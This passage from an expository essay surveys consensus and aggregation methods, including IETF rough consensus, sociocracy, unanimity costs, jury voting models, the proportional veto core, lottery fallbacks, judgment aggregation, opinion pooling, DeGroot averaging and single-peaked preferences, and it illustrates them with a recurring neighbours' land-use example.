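Sheeran's book partly inspired *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), which describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) uses "rough consensus" to write technical standards for the internet. The IETF has participants rather than members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. The paper advises the chair of a working group to ask whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, since somebody will always prefer an alternative. After examining the reasons, the group may change the proposal, persuade the objector that the problem is one of taste, or conclude that the problem is real but not worth fixing. In the last case, if the chair finds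 that the group has truly considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector remains unsatisfied. The chair must explain the decision, and the objector can appeal.

The number of people on each side is supposed to matter very little. If a hundred people reply that a protocol is ready and a few warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus if nobody answers the warning. Resnick also describes the reverse case, in which five active experts have considered and answered a colleague's objection, and the colleague then recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to repeat it. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets none, the chair may declare consensus with five people in favour and a hundred against. This makes packing a meeting useless, but it relies heavily on the chair's technical judgement. Resnick admits that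 an appeals body would find such a case incredibly difficult.

People may also stop pressing an objection before it has been resolved. A tired minority may give in, or two sides may each agree to ignore the flaws in the other's proposal. A chair who looks only for agreement will find it in both cases. Resnick counts neither as consensus, because nobody has answered the technical problems. A Quaker clerk or a UN presiding officer might well accept the same silence as assent.

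At face-to-face meetings, IETF chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. Unlike a show of hands, a hum is hard to count, and the chair is meant to use it only to decide where discussion should start. The wording and order of the questions can change how loudly people hum. Resnick complains that some chairs now treat the louder hum as the winner, and that many IETF decisions have become indistinguishable from votes.

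Sociocracy, a method of running organisations that the Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg developed in his electrical company, requires consent instead of agreement. A facilitator presents a proposal, and participants first make sure they understand it. The guide *Consent Decision-Making* from Sociocracy 3.0, a later variant, tells them to ask what a phrase means but not why the proposal takes the form it does. Participants then give brief reactions, and the facilitator asks for objections. An objection must be an argument that the proposal would cause harm or that the group could clearly improve it; preferring something else isn't enough. They test each argument and amend the proposal until no valid objection remains.

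According to *The Principle of Consent*, also from Sociocracy 3.0, authority lies with the majority under majority rule, with whoever decides to block under unanimity, and with sound arguments under consent. But someone has to decide which arguments are sound. If four participants dismiss the fifth one's argument as a mere preference, they have outvoted that person on whether the argument is sound.

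The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino argues in *The Rule of Non-Opposition* that much of what people call consensus follows a distinct rule, under which a proposal passes once nobody opposes it. The rule requires only consent, which people can give to a proposal they would never have approved in a vote. It suits groups that want to decide without dividing, but Urfalino questions, with good reason, whether it is as democratic as its supporters believe. A new employee who could safely oppose a manager's proposal in a secret ballot would have to object in front of the manager under non-opposition, and silence would count as consent.

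### What unanimity costs

James Buchanan, the economist who had criticised Arrow's ordering condition, and Gordon Tullock gave the classic economic analysis of voting thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They compared two kinds of cost to an individual member. External costs are the harms that other people's decisions impose on that member. These fall as more votes are required and reach zero under unanimity, because the member can veto anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. These rise as more votes are required, and rise steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand concessions. The best threshold minimises the sum of the two costs and need not be one half. For example, a group might sensibly require near-unanimity to take away someone's property but let a small committee choose routine supplies.

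The claim that external costs vanish under unanimity holds only if inaction harms nobody. The political philosopher Brian Barry imagined five strangers in a railway compartment with no sign saying whether smoking is allowed. One smoker can impose smoke on the other four if they need unanimity to forbid smoking, while one non-smoker can stop the rest from smoking if they need unanimity to permit it. Similarly, if the neighbours' plot were already a car park that drained into Ben's cellar, Chloe could protect her parking by vetoing any change, and the water would keep draining into the cellar.

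In 1969, Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor considered a person who is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, and who minds missing a wanted change as much as suffering an unwanted one. They showed that majority rule gives this person the smallest chance of ending up on the losing side. A group that prefers unanimity therefore needs a reason to consider unwanted change worse than unwanted delay. This is easy to believe for a treaty that binds sovereign states, but less plausible for a housing association deciding whether to fix a leaking roof.

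### Unanimous juries

Unanimity may also affect how well a group finds the truth. In the United States, a jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime, on the theory that this protects the innocent. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that the rule can instead make juries more likely to convict innocent people.

Suppose six jurors vote once, without talking, and any vote to acquit sets the defendant free. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. Each juror has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time and considers a wrong conviction as bad as a wrong acquittal. A juror whose clue points to innocence should reason that her vote matters only if the other five vote to convict. If the others follow their clues, then in that case five clues point to guilt and only hers points to innocence, so the defendant is about 97 percent likely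 to be guilty. She should therefore vote to convict, against her own clue.

If all jurors reasoned in this way and always voted to convict, their votes would carry no information, and a juror should then follow her own clue. In the model's equilibrium, jurors with a clue for guilt always vote to convict, and those with a clue for innocence do so about 65 percent of the time. The jury then convicts an innocent defendant 19 percent of the time. If four votes out of six were enough to convict, jurors could follow their clues, and an innocent defendant would be convicted 7 percent of the time. As juries grow, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant approaches zero under majority rule and 23 percent under unanimity.

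Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the model in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. Groups of three or six people had to work out the truth from private clues. Under unanimity, many participants voted for "conviction" against their own clue, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The model assumes that everyone calculates well, whereas in a real group one person who follows a clue for innocence, or makes a mistake, is enough to acquit.

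Real jurors also talk before they vote. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups that could or could not exchange messages before voting. Without messages, the rules produced quite different results, much as theory predicted. When participants could exchange messages, they mostly revealed their clues, the differences between the rules shrank considerably, and decisions improved under all three. The danger that Feddersen and Pesendorfer identified is therefore greatest when people must agree without hearing each other. Quakers and engineers talk first, but the danger could be a real problem for a system that collects approvals online and requires all of them.

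### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving groups of voters veto power in proportion to their size, so that a third of the voters can rule out about a third of the options.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) defines the core exactly. With *m* options and *n* voters, a coalition of *k* voters can veto ⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1 options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A coalition blocks an option if there is a set of options that every member prefers to it, and the coalition has enough vetoes to strike everything outside that set. Its members could then guarantee themselves something they all like better. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option.

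With three voters and four options, the formula gives one veto to each person, two to each pair and three to the whole group. Suppose the neighbours choose among their three original plans and the friend's mixed plan, and Chloe is now in a minority:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | garden | mixed plan | workshop | car park |
| Ben | garden | mixed plan | workshop | car park |
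| Chloe | car park | mixed plan | workshop | garden |

Majority rule chooses the garden, which Chloe likes least. Under the veto procedure, the three take turns striking their least favourite remaining option. Ana strikes the car park, then Ben strikes the workshop, then Chloe strikes the garden, which leaves the mixed plan. The mixed plan survives whatever order they go in. It is also the only option in the core. Ana or Ben alone can block the car park, Chloe alone can block the garden, and Ana and Ben together can block the workshop because both prefer the garden and the mixed plan to it.

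The procedure does not protect the status quo. In a version that the economist Dennis Mueller introduced in 1978, each voter proposes one option and the status quo is added to the list, so any voter can strike it.

The proportional veto core violates independence. If the workshop and the car park drop off the list, a single voter no longer has a veto but a pair has one, so Ana and Ben can block the mixed plan and the garden wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two options. With two options and an odd number of voters, the core always contains just the majority's choice. Minority protection depends on having a longer list, so whoever writes the list has some control over how much protection there is. The core can also fail to decide anything, as in the original cycle among three plans, where no coalition can block any of them.

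The order of striking can also matter. Suppose Ana swaps her second and third choices, so that she prefers the workshop to the mixed plan. If she goes first, then Ben, then Chloe, honest striking leads to the mixed plan. If Ben goes before Ana, he strikes the car park, she strikes the mixed plan, and they get the workshop. Both outcomes are in the core. Going first is a disadvantage for Ana here because she uses her veto on an option Ben would have struck anyway. She could avoid this by striking the mixed plan first. Ben would then have to strike the car park, Chloe would strike the garden, and Ana would get the workshop. Ianovski and Kondratev offer a version without turns, in which all voters strike options at the same speed, starting from the bottom of their rankings.

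Whether a group should want this protection depends on what it is choosing. In Ianovski and Kondratev's example, 60 people rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, while 40 rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* third. The majority's choice is *a*, and the only option in the core is *b*. If the group is choosing a president, 60 percent of the public would constantly challenge *b*. If it is choosing a meeting time, *a* would leave the hall half empty. If it is choosing terms for ending an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the fighting.

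In Moulin's version, a coalition can block an option only if its members agree on which options they prefer to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers dropping this requirement, which would strengthen coalitions' vetoes but can leave every option vetoed. Suppose one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Each vetoes the other's favourite, and together they veto *b* because each prefers another option. In Moulin's version *b* survives because no single option is better for both. His version still gives a guarantee to united coalitions of every size, so *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a test of common ground in machine-written statements.

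The core often does not narrow the choice much. If many people rank a few options at random, the core contains half of the options on average. Real opinions are rarely random, but a group that adopts Moulin's rule will often need a second rule to choose among the options in the core.

### A lottery as the fallback

Every consensus procedure needs a rule for what happens if people don't agree, and that rule affects whether they will. If the status quo continues, everyone who likes it has a reason to block agreement. If the group falls back on a majority vote, the majority only has to wait to get its way. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) suggest falling back on a lottery instead.

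In their basic method, each voter secretly fills in two ballots, one naming a possible consensus option and the other the voter's favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise someone draws one of the favourite ballots at random, and the option it names wins.

Suppose a group of 100 has a faction of 55 and a faction of 45. Members of each value their own option at 100, the other side's at 0 and a compromise at 80. The possible outcomes are worth this much to them:

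| | Each of the 55 | Each of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's option | 100 | 0 |
| Lottery (average value) | 55 | 45 |
| Compromise | 80 | 80 |

Under majority rule, the larger faction can get 100 for certain and has no reason to settle for 80, so the compromise loses even though everyone likes it nearly as much as their favourite. With the lottery as the fallback, a member who blocks the compromise gives up 80 for a chance of 100. That chance is 55 percent for the larger faction and 45 percent for the smaller one, so members of both do better by agreeing. Each member compares only their own prospects, so nobody has to compare one person's 80 with another's.

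Voters also have no reason to lie on the favourite ballot. It takes effect only if the group fails to agree, and it then gives each voter a one in a hundred chance of choosing the outcome. The consensus ballot is less simple. If two people are going to refuse anyway, nobody else can secure the compromise by agreeing to it, so the group could end up with the lottery even though everyone dislikes it. Heitzig and Simmons therefore assume that members can talk and coordinate beforehand. The whole group would then gain by switching from the lottery to the compromise, and no subgroup would gain by switching back.

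The method does not always produce the compromise. If the larger faction had 85 members, the lottery would be worth 85 to them and they would block the compromise. If just one of the 45 valued the compromise at only 40, that person would also prefer the lottery and could force it on the other 99.

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) describes a later method that reduces the power of such holdouts. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 30 means "I will approve this if fewer than 30 percent of voters do not". The organisers work out who approves what, then draw one ballot at random. The winner is the most widely approved option among those that the ballot's voter approves. If 99 people give the compromise a rating of 30 and the eccentric gives it 0, it wins with a probability of 99 percent, and the eccentric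 controls the remaining one percent instead of the whole outcome.

The two researchers simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions, with voters who ranged from honest to highly strategic. On a scale from 0 for a voter's least-liked option to 100 for the favourite, satisfaction averaged about 67 under plurality voting and several other majority methods. It averaged 61 under the new method and 57 under the basic one, which was about the same as drawing a ballot at random. So offering full consensus added almost nothing on average, presumably because few of the simulated groups could reach it. The researchers also compared the new method with range voting, a majority method in which the option with the highest total rating wins. In more than three quarters of cases, the gap in utility between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the difference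 in average utility between the two methods. They conclude that the loss in average utility from fairness is small compared with the inequality under majority rule, but this figure alone doesn't show whether the new method reduces that inequality.

Heitzig and Simmons recommend such methods for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where good and bad luck even out. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants chose between plurality voting and the newer lottery method for dividing real money. A sizable share preferred the lottery method, but those in the majority strongly preferred plurality voting. A group that lets its majority choose the procedure will therefore probably keep majority rule.

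## Combining judgments and averaging opinions

The rules described so far turn rankings into a group result, but many groups have to agree on linked claims instead. A court must give reasons for its verdict, and a committee's report usually argues from findings to a recommendation.

### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that they should build the workshop if the town will permit it and they can afford it, and otherwise not. They disagree about the two conditions:

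| | The town will permit it | We can afford it | We should build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each neighbour's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments are not. Most of the owners think that the town will permit the workshop, most think that they can afford it, and most think that they should not build it. This is the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) traces it to legal scholars who noticed it in courts with several judges. If two out of three judges find that there was a valid contract, and two find that the defendant's conduct would have breached it, but only one finds both, the defendant wins even though a majority accepts each ground for liability.

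A group can run into this problem even if it votes on the claims at different times. List and Pettit imagine a party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well oppose those cuts. A joint statement can become contradictory in the same way if its drafter keeps every sentence that most members accept.

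List and Pettit proved that other rules have the same trouble. They consider two or more people who judge two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that joint claim. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept every claim or its denial), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they already accept). No aggregation rule can turn every combination of such judgments into group judgments with the same three properties if it also meets these conditions:

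- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and it does so in the same way for every claim.

The neighbours' table proves this for three people. Two of them accept that the town will permit the workshop, two accept that they can afford it, and two deny that both conditions hold. Under anonymity and systematicity only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that both conditions hold, so it must also accept each condition, which is again a contradiction. The proof extends to larger odd groups by adding pairs of people who cancel each other out. In an even group, the joint claim and its denial can have equally many supporters,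 so the group would have to accept both or neither.

Systematicity resembles Arrow's independence condition and is the condition groups most often give up. Under a premise-based procedure, the neighbours vote only on the permit and the cost, then draw the conclusion from the results. They build the workshop, although two of them think they shouldn't. List and Pettit give a more extreme case, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but they have to make it because each premise passes 2–1.

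Members may also disagree about which claims are the premises. Someone who is more certain that the workshop is a bad idea than that the budget is sound can reasonably argue backwards from the conclusion. List notes that different choices of premises can lead to different results, so whoever chooses them has some control over the outcome. The procedure also rewards members for misstating their views. If Ben falsely says that the town will refuse the permit, that premise fails 2–1 and he gets the outcome he wants.

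Under a conclusion-based procedure, the neighbours vote only on whether to build, and they decide against it. This follows the majority's view of the decision and lets people agree on what to do without agreeing why. But the group has no position on the reasons. If the permit arrives next month, the owners can't tell from the decision whether they should reconsider. This is a serious defect for a court, which owes the losing side an explanation.

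Both procedures still rely on majority votes, and somebody has to decide beforehand which majorities to follow. A group can avoid that choice by accepting a claim only when a large enough share of its members do. With *k* issues, the accepted claims are certain to be consistent if the share must exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*. The neighbours have three issues, so a claim would need the support of more than two thirds of them, which means all three, and they would reach no view on any issue. With ten issues, a claim would need more than 90 percent support.

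Majority judgments are also consistent if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The group then adopts the judgments of the person in the middle. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but it doesn't do so reliably.

### Linear pooling

Yes-or-no answers also lose information. If we treat each "yes" in the table as a probability of 1 and each "no" as 0, the neighbours' averages are 2/3 for the permit, 2/3 for the money and 1/3 for both. These numbers do not conflict, since two conditions can each be likely even when it is unlikely that both hold. The owners still have to decide whether a one-third chance is good enough to start buying timber.

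Averages of this kind are examples of linear opinion pooling. Each person *i* has a fixed weight *wᵢ*, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The group's probability for an event *A* is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the example of three climate experts who put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the group's probability is 0.5. The paper also states a theorem that if there are at least three mutually exclusive possibilities, linear pooling is the only method that satisfies two conditions. The group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all members hold the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. János Aczél and Carl Wagner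 published a version of the theorem in 1980, and Kevin McConway published another in 1981.

To see why, suppose that next summer will be dry, mixed or wet. For each member and for the group, the probability of "dry or mixed" is the probability of "dry" plus the probability of "mixed". The group's probability for "dry or mixed" must also depend only on the members' probabilities for "dry or mixed". Adding the members' probabilities before combining them must therefore give the same result as combining them before adding. Among methods that keep results between 0 and 1, only weighted averages have this property. With only two possibilities, there are no such sums to match, so other methods also qualify.

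The theorem also rules out trusting different people on different events. Suppose one forecaster gives dry, mixed and wet summers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If a group believes the first about dry summers and the second about the rest, its probabilities add up to 1.4.

The theorem allows one person to have all the weight, but it also allows many fairer distributions. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that the same kinds of condition that lead to averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments.

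A serious weakness of linear pooling is that the result can depend on whether people average their opinions before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the town will grant the permit and Chloe thinks 0.2. An official then drops a hint that is four times as likely if the town will grant it as if it won't. If Ana and Chloe average their opinions first, the hint moves them from 0.5 to 0.8. If each takes the hint into account first, Ana moves to about 0.94 and Chloe to 0.5, and their average is 0.72. Anyone who knows about the hint in advance can therefore influence the group's opinion by choosing when to reveal it.

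Geometric pooling avoids this problem. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each possibility, takes the appropriate root, and rescales the results so they add to 1. Ana and Chloe then get 0.8 in either order. But the rescaling makes the group's probability for one event depend on what members think about other events.

Neither kind of average is right for people who have separate evidence. Suppose three experts start from an even chance, study different data, and each arrive at 0.9. Because their evidence is independent, the group should multiply their probabilities and rescale, which gives about 0.999. But if all three reached 0.9 from the same data, the group should also say 0.9. So the right method depends on what the members have already told each other. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth.

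Asking people for their opinions can also change those opinions. *Reaching a consensus* argues that once members know they are combining their judgments, they learn something about what the others think, and that a rational person has to take this into account. The result of this rethinking may not satisfy the conditions theorists place on a pooling method.

### Averaging until everyone agrees

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members revise their opinions in light of one another's. Each person gives fixed weights to everyone's opinion, including their own, and adopts the weighted average. They then repeat this with the revised opinions, and so on. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner, co-discoverer of the pooling theorem, turned this into a theory of rational consensus and applied it to politics, ethics, science and language.

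Suppose Ana puts the chance that paving the plot would flood Ben's cellar at 0.9, and Ben puts it at 0.3. Ana gives a weight of 0.8 to her own opinion and 0.2 to Ben's. Ben gives 0.4 to Ana's and 0.6 to his own. After one round, Ana's opinion is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and Ben's is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. They continue like this:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
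| 1 | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.674 | 0.038 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |

In every round, Ana moves a fifth of the way towards Ben and he moves two fifths of the way towards her, so they meet at 0.7, twice as far from his starting point as from hers. *The DeGroot Learning Model*, a set of lecture slides by Wolitzky (2022), explains how to find each member's long-run influence in larger groups. These influences are the shares, adding up to 1, that another round of averaging would leave unchanged. Ana's share *a* and Ben's share *b* must satisfy *a* = 0.8*a* + 0.4*b*, so Ana has two thirds of the influence and Ben one third. The consensus is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. The shares depend only on the weights, not on what the two believed at the start.

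Repeated averaging is certain to produce agreement if a chain of trust leads from every member to every other and at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion. Without such chains, it can fail. For example, if Ana and Ben each give their own opinion a weight of 1, neither ever changes their mind. It can also fail when nobody gives weight to their own opinion, since Ana and Ben will swap opinions forever if each gives the other's a weight of 1. Agreement is still possible when trust runs in only one direction. If Ana ignores Ben but he gives her opinion some weight, he gradually adopts her original view.

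More realistic assumptions make agreement less certain. If people listen only to those whose opinions are already close to theirs, the group may split into camps, each with its own consensus. *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks* (Mudekereza, 2025) models groups in which the connections between people change at random. These changes can help a sparsely connected group reach consensus, but in a well-connected group they can slow learning and cause lasting disagreement.

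People may agree on a view without having a good reason for it. If Ana reduced Ben's weight from 0.2 to 0.02, the two would settle on about 0.87 instead of 0.7, although neither had learned anything about drains. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study people who each start with an independent and imperfect clue to the truth. In a large society, repeated averaging leads everyone to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the society grows. A prominent group that everyone listens to can keep the society from reaching the truth.

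Lehrer argued that people who respect each other are rationally committed to the procedure. Refusing to average amounts to giving everybody else a weight of zero, which he considered dogmatic. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, reply that this commitment binds only people who have already accepted the model. Ben may have good reason to take Ana's opinion into account once. When she then moves from 0.9 to 0.78, he learns that she listens to him but nothing new about his cellar, so if he averages again, he counts the same evidence twice.

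Lehrer and Wagner also interpreted the rounds as each using a different kind of expertise. The first weights reflect who knows about cellars, the next reflect who is good at recognising people who know about cellars, and so on. Martini and colleagues object that nobody can make sensible judgments of this kind beyond the first few levels. They also cite research on expert judgment finding that the people others regard as experts usually do not perform better.

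### Does talking improve a group's estimates?

Averaging independent guesses often works very well. In 1907 the British scientist Francis Galton reported that the middle guess of nearly 800 visitors to a country fair came very close to the weight of an ox. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If everyone errs in the same direction, averaging does not help, and talking may make matters worse. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that people who see others' estimates usually move towards the more common values. The estimates of a biased crowd then cluster more tightly around a wrong answer, which can look like agreement.

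In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw either nothing, the average of the others' estimates, or all of the others' estimates. When students saw information about others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups' collective estimates did not become reliably more accurate.

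Social influence can make individuals more accurate even if it doesn't improve the group's average. If the right answer is 50 and two people guess 40 and 60, both become correct by moving to their average, which was already 50. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, so nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange.

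Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that the collective estimate can improve too, depending on who sees whose answers. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), they recruited 1,360 people online, put them in groups of 40, and asked them for numerical estimates, such as the calories in a plate of food. Most participants could revise their answers twice after seeing information about others' estimates. When everybody in a group had the same number of contacts, the average estimate became more accurate. People with better initial answers tended to revise less, which gave them more influence, much as Ana's smaller concessions did. When one central person was connected to everyone else, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this made it more accurate.

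These participants saw numbers but could not explain them. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues studied face-to-face discussion in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). At a live event, they asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of four group answers, from 20 people in all, was more accurate than the average of thousands of initial individual answers. The groups did not hear one another, so their errors could still cancel out.

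The results conflict less than they seem to. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total and found that the effect of social influence depends on how the initial estimates are spread as well as on the shape of the network. Differences in skill also matter. In simulations reported in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, plain averaging beat discussion when all members were about equally good, but discussion did better in the long run when some were much better than others, because members gradually learned whom to follow. A group that meets only once may not have time to learn that.

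### Disputes about values

All these experiments used questions with a known answer. Suppose that Ben and Chloe agree on the risk of flooding, but Ben thinks a dry cellar matters more than convenient parking and Chloe disagrees. If there is no correct answer, there are no errors for averaging to cancel, so the average of their views is not a better estimate. It may not even describe a possible decision, since there is no option halfway between a garden and a car park. The findings about social pressure are more likely to apply to such disagreements, because a prominent member can influence the others on any subject.

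Getting people to share information honestly is also harder when they want different outcomes. List reviews models of juries in which members share private clues before they vote. If all the jurors would want the same verdict once they knew all the facts, each gains by telling the truth. If some would convict and others acquit even when they knew all the facts, a juror may do better by misreporting a clue.

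Martini and colleagues nevertheless think that repeated averaging suits values better than facts. They interpret the weights as how much each person cares about satisfying the others. Friends choosing a restaurant may still want to agree after one round of concessions, so they have a reason to continue. If one friend keeps insisting on Thai food, the others learn that she feels strongly about it and may reasonably give her more influence.

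This is plausible for a dinner among friends, but it gives stubborn people more influence over the result. Martini and colleagues acknowledge that a person may refuse to move because she has strong preferences or because she doesn't care about anyone else's. Averaging treats both cases alike. In a dispute between opponents, the weights would decide much of the outcome, and the two sides would have to agree on them first.

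People can sometimes agree on moral questions by talking, though. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Navajas and colleagues asked more than 3,000 people at live events to rate how acceptable controversial actions were, and then to try to agree on a rating in groups of three. The groups that succeeded often included someone who was confident in a moderate view and others who were less sure of their extreme views. The confident moderates influenced the group's rating most and seem to have acted as mediators. The study shows how these groups came to agree, but there was no correct answer to check their ratings against.

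## How discussion could make preferences easier to combine

In those moral debates, every view was a point on one rating scale, so a group could look for a position in the middle. The three plans for the neighbours' plot have no obvious middle. But if discussion leads people to see their options as points on a line, majority rule stops producing cycles, even if they never agree on which option is best.

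### The median result

Suppose that Dana and another neighbour, Emil, join the three owners, and that the five have to decide how many parking spaces to build. They rank the numbers like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Dana | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Emil | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

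These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that everyone's rankings fit one shared line of options, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Dana likes two spaces best. She prefers three to four and one to none, but she could rank one space above or below three because they lie on opposite sides of her favourite. Someone who wanted either no spaces or four, and disliked everything in between, would not fit the line.

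In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that, with an odd number of people and single-peaked preferences, the median person's favourite wins every majority comparison. Here the median person is Dana, who favours two spaces and has two people on each side of her. Ana, Ben and Dana prefer two spaces to three or four, and Dana, Emil and Chloe prefer two spaces to one or none, so two spaces beats every other number 3–2. This works for any such group because the median person and everyone on one side of her always form a majority.

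Cycles are also impossible. If the neighbours remove the winning option, two spaces, their rankings of the remaining numbers still fit the line, so one of those numbers beats each of the others. Repeating this step gives the group's full ranking, which is two, one, three, none, four.

The five could reach the same result without a ballot if each wrote down a favourite number and somebody picked the middle one. They would still be following majority rule, since a majority would prefer the middle number to any other. Hervé Moulin, who proposed the proportional veto, proved in 1980 that median rules of this kind give people with single-peaked preferences no reason to lie. If Chloe asked for 40 spaces instead of 4, the average would jump from 2 to 9.2, but the median would stay at 2. She could move the median only by asking for fewer than 2 spaces, which would move it further from what she wants.

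This solution gives up only one of Arrow's conditions, the unrestricted domain. Majority rule works as long as the rankings fit a line, but the original rankings of the garden, the workshop and the car park do not. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. But Ben ranks the garden last, Chloe the workshop and Ana the car park, so no plan can go in the middle. Once Ben learns about his cellar and moves the car park to last place, nobody ranks the garden last. The rankings then fit a line with the garden between the workshop and the car park, and the garden wins because it is the median voter's favourite.

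### From a conversation to a line

The political theorist David Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion could produce this kind of order, and Dryzek and List developed the idea in their answer to Riker. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, contrasts agreement on what to do with agreement on the dimension along which the options differ. Agreement on the dimension is a form of meta-consensus, because people can have it and still want different things. List divides the argument into three claims:

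1. Discussion leads people to see the issue in terms of one shared dimension.
2. It leads them to agree on where each option lies on that dimension.
3. It leads each person to choose a favourite position and to like options less the further they are from it.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates these steps with electricity. People who compare power plants may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares mostly about the environment will rank wind first, gas second and coal third. Someone who cares mostly about cost will rank them in the reverse order, and people in between will put gas first. They disagree about what to build,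 but no mix of people with these rankings can produce a majority cycle.

List treats the first claim as mainly a matter of values, the second as often a matter of fact, and the third as a matter of rationality. He considers the first by far the most demanding, but still more realistic than unanimity.

Bringing people closer to the same answer also does little to prevent cycles. William Gehrlein measured how alike people's rankings are and found only a weak connection with the absence of cycles. By contrast, a shared line helps even if it doesn't fit everyone. Studies from 1969 and 1970 found that majority preferences are likely to be consistent if 75 percent of people, or even fewer, have rankings that fit the same line.

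People's rankings can also come to fit a shared line even if they don't understand it. They may copy the rankings of politicians they trust, and if those rankings fit a line, theirs will too. This would prevent cycles just as well, but discussion would deserve little credit for it.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the argument with data from nine deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, discuss an issue for a weekend and answer the survey again. Participants ranked between three and five options on each of 13 issues. Six polls for electricity companies in Texas asked how to meet the demand for power, and three of these also asked about broader goals, such as low costs and a clean environment. An Australian poll asked whether to replace the Queen as head of state, and a British one asked how to change the monarchy. A poll in New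 Haven, Connecticut, asked about the local airport and sharing property taxes between towns.

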